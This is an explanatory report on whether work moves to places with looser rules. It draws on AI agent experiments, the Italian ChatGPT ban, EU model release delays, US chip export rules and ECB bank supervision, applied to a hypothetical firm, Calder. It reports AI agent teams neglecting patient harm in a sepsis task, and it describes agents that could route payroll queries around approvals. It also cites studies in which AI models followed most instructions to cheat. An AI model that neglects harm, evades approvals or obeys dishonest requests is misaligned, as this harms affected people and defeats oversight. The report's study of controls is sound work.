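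Work can also end up under weak controls because each agent does only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost under $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. In the other, they built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract readers.

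The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' average scores fell below those of single agents.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

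Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used an AI model to search the agents' transcripts for three behaviors: testing the finished software on real data, noticing harm to patients, and trying to fix it. These behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but only 16 percent in the news task, which could be chance. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers only observed these behaviors rather than assigning them at random.

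They then tried several remedies. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One agent responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
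| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination worked most reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

The agents in these teams all ran on Claude models and worked under the same rules. At Calder, unequal rules could make the problem worse. IT's agent may assume that finance has approved the query, while finance's agent assumes that IT checks what it runs. A safety lead could catch this, but in the experiment the lead could change any project file. An agent with that much access across departments would be a tempting way around the rules, so Calder should let its lead stop tasks but not run them.

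The software that checks task labels doesn't rely on any agent to notice a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing an agent's permissions at every hand-off and checking authorization again before each sensitive action. Those controls would stop the payroll query whether it resulted from training, an instruction, ignorance or inattention.

### An experiment that would settle it

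A direct test would use two simulated departments that are identical except for their rules. Each has an agent with the same model, tools and data. A third agent receives a task, such as the list of mismatched overtime claims, and may send it to either department.

For each run, the software randomly decides which department requires an approval and how long the approval takes. It also shuffles the departments' names and the order the agent sees them in. Otherwise, a habit of sending database work to anything called "IT" would look like a preference for loose rules. The outcome is the share of tasks that go to the looser department, which will be close to 50 percent if the rules make no difference. Researchers would need just under 400 tasks in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

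Varying the length of the approval would show how large the gap in strictness must be before agents respond. In the payroll example, an agent that considers only money should move a query once the gap exceeds $5. Real agents may ignore much larger gaps or react to very small ones.

Some runs should include a delay that isn't caused by a rule, such as a queue at one department. If agents avoid the queue as much as an approval that takes just as long, they are avoiding delay, and Calder could keep work in finance by approving requests faster. If they avoid the approval more, faster approvals won't be enough.

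Further conditions would separate the three causes.

| What researchers change | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|
| Training: the same model before and after extra training that rewards finished tasks | The looser department's share rises after the training |
| Instruction: no mention of speed or cost, "be quick", or "be cheap" | The share rises when the instruction mentions speed or cost |
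| Information: the agent sees both departments' rules or neither | The share is near 50 percent without the rules and falls when the agent sees them |

If agents send a larger share of work to the looser department when they can see the rules, they are using the rules to find it, and publishing every department's guardrails to them would increase leakage. Agents may also discover the difference on their own, so the test should give each agent a series of tasks and have it record how long they took.

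Calder could run a small version of this test on its own systems. It would pick a harmless type of query that two departments can both answer, and randomly choose each week which department requires approval. If the queries move to whichever department doesn't require it, Calder will have measured the effect with its own agents and instructions.

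## Whether people and companies take AI work where rules are looser

People and companies can also move AI work to where rules are looser, without an agent choosing for them. In experiments, people cheated more through a machine when they didn't have to tell it explicitly to cheat. Large AI developers have released most of their models in Europe on time despite its stricter data protection law, but have delayed or withheld some. This evidence comes from AI rather than banking, and none of it measures leakage.

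### What a count of unapproved tools can't show

Suppose Calder extends the legal department's strict rule to marketing, and some writers start pasting drafts into personal chatbot accounts. A staff survey might reveal this if people answered honestly. But comparing strict and lenient employers can mislead, because the same use of a tool is more likely to count as unapproved under strict rules.

Suppose two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 employees, 300 of whom use a personal chatbot account for work. One company allows this and the other forbids it, so a survey of unapproved use would find 0 percent at the first and 30 percent at the second. The ban would seem to have driven people to personal accounts, even though staff at both companies behave the same way.

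A better study would count all work done on personal accounts, whether allowed or not, before and after an employer tightens its rules. It would also track employers that did not change their rules. If the strict employer's approved agents then run 500 fewer tasks a month than expected, and personal accounts run 100 more than expected, leakage is one fifth.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

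Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide what each person may use. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people are less honest when a machine acts for them. Each participant saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Reporting honestly would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

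In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used a machine in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

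To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to state, for example, that the machine should report a 2 as a 6, whereas with the dial, the participant only had to turn it toward profit. Köbis and colleagues propose that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them cheat without seeing themselves that way. An analyst at Calder who would never write "skip finance's approval" might still choose a setting called "fastest".

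The second experiment is closer to a choice between rules, because people could report the rolls themselves instead of using the machine. About half delegated to the machine regardless of the method on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the dial and the training examples to attract more people than the explicit rules. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as in the first experiment. An easier way to cheat therefore didn't change how many people used the machine, though it did change how they behaved when they used it.

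In a supplementary study, participants who could compare agents' past reports of die rolls preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. If Calder's staff could see which department's agents were the most permissive, some might choose agents on that basis.

### Machines refuse less often than colleagues

Someone in IT may refuse to help an analyst avoid a check, which makes the task harder to move. Köbis and colleagues' later experiments suggest that an AI model is less likely than a person to refuse.

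In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between humans and machines. In a similar experiment, the task was to report earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. People asked for slightly more cheating from machines, which they intended to declare 82.9 percent of the income, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

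The agents' responses differed much more. Across the two experiments, humans followed roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models followed about 95 percent in the die-roll experiment and 60 percent in the tax experiment. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All have had several successors, so current rates may be quite different.

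Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models with three messages, ranging from a general reminder about honesty to a ban on misreporting die rolls. They placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that agents break a rule far less often when it comes from the user than when it is in a document. Köbis and colleagues find the result discouraging because someone has to write a separate ban for every kind of task. Calder's labeling software could reduce that work by adding the right ban to each request.

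No participant in these experiments chose between departments or risked a job. Misreporting a die roll is also plainly dishonest, while sending a query to IT may seem harmless, so the rates in these experiments can't predict how many analysts would send their queries there.

### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. During the ban, Italy's workforce was under a stricter rule than workers in neighboring countries, so economists could compare the two groups.

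*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The 50 percent refers only to releases, which are finished versions of software, by users who listed an employer or other organization. About 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users who listed no organization.

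The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after. They found no significant effect on the overall amount or quality of Italian users' output.

Less experienced Italian users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on a given day. The increase lasted two business days and then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Experienced users closed somewhat fewer reported bugs and requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have given beginners wrong answers they didn't catch, or may have distracted them. That explanation concerns the ChatGPT of 2023 and may not apply to current models.

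Some people got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians suddenly began searching for and using tools that bypass national blocks more often. Many employers prohibit such tools on work devices, so much of this activity may have taken place on private devices, where employers' logs would not record it.

But the study can't show how much ChatGPT use continued. Output may have held steady because people bypassed the ban, switched to tools it didn't cover, such as GitHub's Copilot, or hadn't relied on ChatGPT much. The ban also ended too soon to show whether companies would have moved work abroad.

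### A game between states and companies

A company can respond to a strict national rule in more ways than an individual programmer can. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe what follows as a game with three steps:

1. A state regulates what companies do inside its borders. It starts there because its staff and police can detect violations more cheaply at home.
2. Each company complies, leaves the market or evades the rule. Evasion here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still trying to serve customers in the first country.
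3. The state either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to activities abroad.

Google Books is their example of successful evasion. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Europeans could use the service, but European copyright law did not cover the scanning, because it took place elsewhere.

AI developers may also be able to avoid EU copyright rules by training their models elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to some companies outside Europe and requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But it is unclear whether that copyright law covers training in another country. Lancieri and colleagues point out that developers therefore still have a reason to train outside the EU.

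The third step can close such a gap. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the 2018 CLOUD Act, which requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, even among companies that sell digital products, partly because companies expect governments to respond. They support this judgment with examples but do not measure how often evasion happens.

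States also have reasons not to extend their rules. If many states extended them, companies would face conflicting obligations that they could not escape by moving. A country with light rules may benefit from the companies it attracts. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports from technology companies, while some of the harm from its low taxes and light regulation fell on other EU countries.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

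A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is a recent example of the third step. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but companies based in China could still use such chips over the internet through data centers in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

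Under the rule, whether exporters need a license depends on who will use the computing power as well as where the chips are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. A company also counts as based there if its ultimate parent is. The threshold is 12 million units on a US measure of chip performance, and linked data centers count as one. A license can also become necessary if a data center starts serving such customers after it has the chips.

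The rule also puts pressure on countries with lighter controls. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Such threats make hosting the work less attractive. Calder could similarly discourage IT from accepting payroll queries without finance's approval by charging it for the risks.

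The extent of any earlier evasion is disputed. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the necessary licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the license requirement had existed since 2023. Its earlier guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) likewise applied the requirement to companies headquartered in the restricted countries or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, thinks some of the statements in the new rule about the legality of past remote access could be challenged.

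The rule shows that US officials thought remote access was worth stopping, but not how much computing moved abroad. It is too new for anyone to know how much remote access it will stop. Data centers that already served these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

Export restrictions are also more extreme than most AI regulation, because they can deny a company chips altogether. A rule that only adds paperwork gives a company much less reason to move.

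### Models that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what AI developers do when a market they want to sell in has stricter rules. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The table shows the share that arrived in the EU and UK later than in the United States or not at all.

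| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |

Delays were therefore the exception, even at Meta. The UK always got the most capable model of the time without delay. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached the EU 71 days late, but software developers there could use the model from the start.

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. The attributions rely on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready.

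Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how developers will respond to enforcement.

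Delays became less common, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. This may be because companies had more to gain from selling everywhere, or because regulators' explanations made the rules easier to follow. Companies released some 2026 models only to selected organizations, and Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models because of US export controls. GovAI suggests that US security policy may now restrict European access to advanced AI more than regulation does.

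The study records when models became available, not where companies built them, so it doesn't contradict Lancieri and colleagues' argument about training abroad. A developer can train a model in the United States to avoid European copyright law and still release it late in Europe because of data protection law. All four companies are American, so many may have had little AI development in Europe to move.

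A company can also stay in a market and comply only partly. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that 20 summaries were missing when enforcement began in August 2026. Some of the published summaries were vague about which models they covered. Google, for example, used a single document for a broad family of models.

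### When companies move, wait or comply

An invented example shows how the same rule can lead to different responses. A new rule would require a developer to change how it trains a model, at a cost of $4 million. Training the model in another country instead would cost $1 million. But if the first country then extended its rule abroad, the developer would have to make the changes anyway and pay a $3 million fine. If *p* is the chance of that happening, then in millions of dollars

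expected cost of moving = 1 + 7*p*.

Moving is cheaper than complying if *p* is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. Expecting the state to respond can therefore deter a company from moving, even if the state never has to act. This supports Lancieri and colleagues' explanation of why evasion is rare.

The developer could also wait three months for the regulator to explain the rule. If there is a 50 percent chance that the explanation reduces the cost of compliance from $4 million to $1 million, the expected cost is $2.5 million, plus three months of lost sales. The table compares the options when *p* is 50 percent.

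| Expected cost | Market worth $10 million a year | Market worth $2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Comply now | $4 million | $4 million |
| Move training abroad | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Wait three months | $5 million | $3 million |
| Cheapest option | Comply | Wait |

If *p* falls to 10 percent, moving costs $1.7 million and becomes the cheapest option in both markets. The developer would leave a market altogether only if the cheapest option cost more than it expected to earn there.

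A developer can avoid a rule by moving work only if the rule applies to a step that can be done elsewhere, such as scanning books or training a model. If the rule covers what the developer may offer European customers, it must comply, wait to launch or stay out of the European market. Developers have more reason to wait when a rule is unclear or may soon be relaxed. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes that the European Parliament is considering changes that would make the EU's data rules easier for AI developers to follow.

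Calder's departments may wait too. If head office announces that agents may not handle "sensitive" documents but doesn't define the word, marketing might stop using agents for everything except trade-fair notices. An investigator would find zero leakage, because marketing's agent tasks would drop sharply and IT's wouldn't increase. But the rule would also have stopped harmless work, and Calder could restore much of it by explaining which documents it meant.

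## Whether central supervision stops the movement or redirects it

In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervising about 130 of the euro area's largest banks, while national authorities kept supervising the smaller ones. Both groups still had to follow the same capital rules, so economists could study the effect of changing only the supervisor. The large banks became more cautious, and some of the riskier lending moved to smaller banks. It is less clear whether total risk fell, and all of this evidence comes from banking.

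The arrangement is officially called the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). It covers banks with more than €30 billion in assets and some smaller ones that are important to their home country. Each bank has a joint team of ECB staff and national supervisors, usually led by someone from a different country than the bank. Calder would have something similar if a head office team read the agents' logs in its largest departments and the small departments kept reading their own.

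### One borrower, two supervisors

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studies 43 German banks that use their own supervisor-approved risk models. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of the banks, and the other 14 stayed with the German authorities. The models give each loan a risk weight, which is the percentage of the loan that counts toward the capital requirement. Supervisors can influence these weights when they review the models.

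Haselmann, Singla and Vig compared the ratings that both kinds of bank gave to the same firms, before and after the change. If a firm got into trouble, both of its banks should have noticed.

Risk weights at the ECB's banks, which had averaged 47 percent, rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those at the other banks. If the capital requirement were 10 percent, a €10 million loan with a 47 percent weight would require €470,000 of capital. At 54 percent it would require €540,000, or 15 percent more.

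The loans had not become riskier, since losses on them did not change relative to the other banks' losses. The ECB's banks also raised their estimates of a firm's chance of default by 4.1 percent relative to the other banks' estimates for the same firm. This comparison is especially useful because a firm's chance of default should not depend on which bank estimates it.

The ECB was short of staff at first, so national supervisors made up most of the teams for its smaller banks. When Haselmann and colleagues excluded those banks, they found a larger increase in risk weights, of 8.4 points. They also tested an invented threshold of €15 billion among banks that all stayed under national supervision and found no change.

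### The large banks' earlier advantage

Before 2014, the German authorities supervised all 43 banks under one set of rules. Yet for the same firm, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller banks did, even though their losses on these loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. After the ECB took over, the difference in risk weights disappeared.

Haselmann and colleagues suspect that large banks had influenced their supervisors, for instance because the banks could offer them attractive jobs. If the supervisors had mainly wanted to protect the local economy, they would be expected to have favored troubled banks, and they did not. But this evidence about motives is indirect, and the larger banks' models were also better at identifying risky borrowers, so the supervisors may have had an honest reason to trust them.

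In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019) found, using data from several countries, that central supervision had the strongest effect on banks that were huge by European standards, such as those with more than €500 billion in assets. It had no special effect on the largest bank in each country, which should have had the most local influence, so they reject the idea that dominant local banks had captured their supervisors. They think the ECB gave more weight to the damage a giant bank could do across borders.

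The two studies agree that central supervision changed how very large banks were treated, but they disagree about why national supervisors had been more lenient. Calder would need to know the reason before choosing a remedy. A reviewer from another department would help if IT's reviewers were protecting their colleagues, but would help less if they didn't count the harm that IT's agents cause in other departments.

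### Where the risky lending went

After the change, the banks supervised by the ECB reduced their lending to the same firm by about 10 percent relative to nationally supervised banks. They also cut lending to the riskiest quarter of firms by 15 percent relative to the other banks and to safer firms. They did not clearly reduce their total holdings of corporate bonds, but they sold many of the risky ones, and smaller banks ended up holding most of those.

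The 10 percent figure is a difference between two groups, so it can't be converted into a leakage share. Suppose a firm had borrowed €100 million from each kind of bank. The table shows three outcomes that would all produce a relative decline of about 10 percent.

| | ECB's bank lends | Other bank lends | Total | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces the cut | €90 million | €100 million | €190 million | 0% |
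| The other bank replaces all of it | €95 million | €105 million | €200 million | 100% |
| The other bank expands and nobody cuts | €100 million | €110 million | €210 million | None to measure |

German totals suggest an outcome closer to the second or third than the first. Lending by the banks the ECB supervises fell only slightly and smaller banks expanded a lot, so total lending did not fall. But low interest rates and a good economy also helped the smaller banks grow, and they would have made some of their new loans anyway.

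Activity moves only if someone is willing to take it, and individual firms could not always replace the loans they lost. Firms that had borrowed only from ECB-supervised banks ended up with 8 to 10 percent less debt than similar firms that had borrowed only from other banks. They also had 4 to 5 percent lower sales and 2.5 percent fewer employees. *Regulatory Credit Supply Shocks, Reallocation, And Real Economic Outcomes* (Bhamidipati, Kashyap and Tantri, 2026) found that when regulators in India restricted weak banks, the risky firms those banks dropped were largely unable to borrow from nonbanks instead.

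Haselmann and colleagues describe the German shift as risky business moving to the more lenient supervisor. But in their figures, both groups of banks reported the same risk weights for the same firm after 2014, so by this measure the strictness gap had closed. Before 2014, the large banks had needed less capital for the same loan, which gave them a reason to make more risky loans than they would have under equal treatment. Some of the later shift may just have reversed that extra lending. National supervisors could still be more lenient in ways that risk weights don't capture, such as how thoroughly they inspect a bank.

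The same ambiguity could arise at Calder. Suppose finance's agents had for years been exempt from an approval that IT's agents needed, and head office then ended the exemption. If queries moved from finance to IT afterward, looser rules could not be the reason, because both departments would now have the same rules.

### What a distant supervisor may miss

A good risk model ranks borrowers who later default as riskier than those who don't. Haselmann and colleagues scored the banks' models on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

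| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that stayed with the German authorities | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ECB's larger banks, with more international teams | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Banks supervised by national authorities improved, while those supervised by the ECB got slightly worse, mainly at ranking safer borrowers. Default estimates at the ECB's larger banks also moved 6 percent closer together relative to those at the other banks. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them, as Hayek would have expected.

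The loss was small, though, and the banks supervised by the ECB still had the better models. This makes the shift in lending more worrying, because risky loans moved to banks that were worse at judging them. But authorities can close a small bank more easily than a large one if it fails. Haselmann and colleagues leave open whether the financial system as a whole became safer.

A central team at Calder might require approval for every query that mentions salaries, because it can't tell a routine check from an unusual one. Including someone from finance on the team would help, as long as that person didn't decide alone.

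### Banks that shrank to avoid the ECB

European leaders announced the €30 billion threshold in December 2012, but the ECB applied it to each bank's size at the end of 2013. Banks near the threshold therefore had a year to get below it. *Seeking My Supervisor* (Ben-David, Cerulli and colleagues, 2018) found eight that did. Two of them had split into separate companies, and the ECB decided to supervise the parts anyway. The other six stayed with their national supervisors.

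The economists found no similar break at €15 billion or €40 billion, or at €30 billion in the years before and after, which suggests that the threshold caused the break. One of the six banks spun off part of its business and shrank from €30.5 billion to €26 billion. The others reported fewer loans, fixed assets or derivatives. Several banks seem to have reclassified loans as bad and set money aside for the losses, which reduces a bank's assets on paper even if its business stays the same. Ben-David and colleagues consider this manipulation, although a strict supervisor might also want a bank to recognize its losses early.

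*The Burden of Bank Supervision* (Cerulli, Fiordelisi and Marques-Ibanez, 2021) compares loans to the same firm and finds that banks near the threshold cut their lending by about 10 percent relative to other banks, and by up to 18 percent for the smallest firms. Banks that stayed just below the threshold earned lower profits from 2014 to 2018 because they gave up new business, and lighter supervision did not make up for the loss. This may be one reason why only a handful of banks crossed the threshold.

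Even a few such banks can distort the evidence. They shrank sharply but counted as nationally supervised, which made the ECB's banks look less restrained by comparison. When Ben-David and colleagues gave these banks less weight, their estimate of how much central supervision reduced a bank's assets rose from 7.2 to 9.2 percent.

If Calder announced that head office would review every department running more than 10,000 agent tasks a month, IT could have its agents bundle several queries into one task. Calder could prevent this by using task counts from before the announcement. It could also follow the ECB's example and treat a department that splits in two as a single department.

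### Evidence from other countries

Altavilla and colleagues used credit registers from 15 European countries, though data problems kept some of the countries out of the estimates. Banks that came under ECB supervision then lent less to firms that were behind on their payments. For a firm whose credit quality was one standard deviation worse, the reduction was about 8 percent in countries hit hard by the sovereign debt crisis and 5 percent elsewhere. The same banks' lending to firms with no late payments rose by 11 to 15 percent. Banks in the Czech Republic and Romania, which are outside the euro area, showed no such change.

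The effect was largest in countries with weak public institutions. A later paper by Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2024), *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, also cites national supervisors' limited resources and concern about jobs at the borrowing firms. Agarwal and colleagues found much the same about lenient state supervisors in the United States.

Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, studied about 3,800 banks in 18 countries from 2010 to 2021. Banks supervised by the ECB became more resilient, and their lending fluctuated less. Their lending may also have grown more slowly, but that estimate is uncertain.

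The study also reports positive spillovers to banks outside central supervision. When the ECB supervised 10 percentage points more of a country's banking assets, loans at the country's other banks grew about 1.1 percentage points faster a year. The study is descriptive, so it can't establish that central supervision caused the faster growth.

### How the findings fit together

The positive spillovers are consistent with the German study, in which risk moved to smaller banks. "Positive" here means that the smaller banks lent more, and they did so in Germany too. Baum and colleagues suggest that a more stable banking system may have benefited everyone. Smaller banks may also have picked up business that the ECB's banks no longer wanted. The spillover was weaker in countries where a few large banks dominate the market, which fits the second explanation, since smaller banks there have more trouble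 winning customers.

The remaining disagreement is about risk. Baum and colleagues found no clear change in the smaller banks' bad loans, capital or distance from failure. However, their estimate for bad loans is too imprecise to rule out a change. For the same 10-point increase in the ECB's share, it is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of bad loans to a rise of 1.1 points. The German study followed individual borrowers, so it could detect a shift toward riskier firms before those firms defaulted. A bank's overall figures may not show such a shift for years, particularly when the economy is doing well.

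The studies also differ about safe firms. Altavilla and colleagues found that banks supervised by the ECB lent more to these firms, while the German study found a relative decline in lending overall. An overall figure can hide differences between firms, and Germany may not be typical. In both studies, though, lending by ECB-supervised banks shifted from riskier to safer firms.

Central supervision therefore reduced risk at the banks it covered, and in Germany it probably shifted some of that risk to smaller banks. None of the studies measures how much of the risk moved elsewhere.

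### When only one rule is the same

The ECB had common capital rules to enforce. Other attempts at harmonization have aligned a rule across countries but left each country to enforce it or to set a related rule itself.

In 2011 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, raised capital requirements for a group of banks across Europe. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that these banks inflated their reported capital by exploiting the discretion they had in calculating it. Suppose a bank has €80 million in capital and €1,000 million in risk-weighted assets, and must now hold capital equal to 9 percent of those assets. It can raise €10 million from its owners, or it can count as capital €10 million of something it already has that did not previously qualify. It reports 9 percent either way, but only the first option gives it more money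 to absorb losses.

The same thing could happen with a shared approval rule at Calder. If the rule doesn't define approval, IT might count a half-second automatic check as approval, while finance has a person read each request. Both would report that every payroll query goes through approval.

The economist Viral Acharya argued in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?* (2003) that aligning one rule across countries while another still differs can make matters worse. In his model, a strict country closes failing banks and a lenient one keeps them open. Banks that expect leniency take more risk, so the lenient country needs a higher capital requirement to compensate. If an international agreement gives both countries the same requirement, the lenient country's banks have too little capital for the risks they take. Competition from these banks also reduces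 profits at banks in the strict country, which puts pressure on that country to become lenient too.

Suppose finance and IT adopt the same approval step, but finance suspends an agent after a serious error and IT lets it keep running. IT's staff then have less reason to approve requests carefully. Finance also loses work whenever it suspends an agent, so its head may eventually stop suspending them. Calder could avoid this by applying the same suspension rule in both departments, or by requiring more review in IT while IT remains lenient about errors.

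Acharya's argument is theoretical. The German banks show that unequal enforcement of the same rules can favor some banks over others, but they don't show strict enforcers becoming more lenient. Partial harmonization can still be worthwhile if the remaining differences matter little or another rule offsets them.

### Reciprocity and incomplete agreements

Economists know less about how well reciprocity has worked. The UK leakage estimate of one third comes from a period without reciprocity, so it shows how large leakage can be but not how much reciprocity reduces it in practice.

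The German results point to a weakness in reciprocity, which carries over the buffer percentage but leaves the home supervisor to judge the risk. The supervisor can apply another country's buffer faithfully and still be lenient about risk weights. With a 2 percent buffer, a €10 million loan needs an extra €108,000 of capital if its risk weight is 54 percent, but only €94,000 if the weight is 47 percent.

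An agreement can also push business toward countries that have not joined it. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, found that when a cooperation agreement between national supervisors covered some of a banking group's foreign operations, the group moved lending and risk to its subsidiaries in countries outside the agreement. This changed a country's foreign lending by 21 percent on average, and by more where supervision was weak. The agreements were about cooperation in general, so the figure is only indirect evidence about reciprocity. But it suggests that supervisors should try to include the countries with the weakest supervision, though these may be the hardest to persuade.

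Banks may also respond by changing their legal form. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* uses a theoretical model to show that a central supervisor monitors international banks more closely than national supervisors do. The closer monitoring can encourage banks to expand through branches instead of subsidiaries, which leaves their home country's deposit insurance fund with more of the risk. Some banks may not expand abroad at all.

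Calder's payroll rule would have a similar gap if finance, HR and IT agreed to enforce it and marketing did not. An agent that could no longer use IT to avoid the approval might try marketing, whose staff know even less about payroll data.

### What each remedy closes and leaves open

The table compares five remedies. The first four columns summarize evidence and arguments from banking. The last column is inference, because the banking studies did not test these measures on AI agents.

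| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open | Strength of the banking evidence | Nearest measure for AI agents (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same written rule | Differences in the text | Unequal enforcement, vague definitions and banks that rate their own risks | Strong evidence that it is not enough, from US examinations, German risk weights and the 2011 capital increase | One policy for all departments that defines terms such as "approval" |
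| Same enforcer | Unequal enforcement among the units it covers | Units below the threshold, and local knowledge that the enforcer lacks | Good for lower risk at the covered banks, unclear for total risk | One team that reads every department's logs and includes someone who knows the work |
| Common minimum | Competition to go below the minimum | Differences above it, and units it doesn't cover | Mostly theory. After 2015, US banks that had to meet one became safer while sister companies without one became weaker. | Logs, readable task labels and a minimum amount of review in every department |
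| Reciprocity | The advantage of a lighter home rule when lending abroad | Countries that don't take part, nonbanks and lenient judgments of risk | Weak and mostly indirect | IT's software holds payroll queries until finance approves them |
| Limits on internal transfers | Large or unusually favorable dealings between a bank and its affiliates | Other routes, such as dividends paid to the parent and reinvested in the bank | Limited. US groups moved capital after 2015 without breaking the limits. | A daily cap on the payroll records that other departments' agents can receive, and a record of reviewers who change departments |
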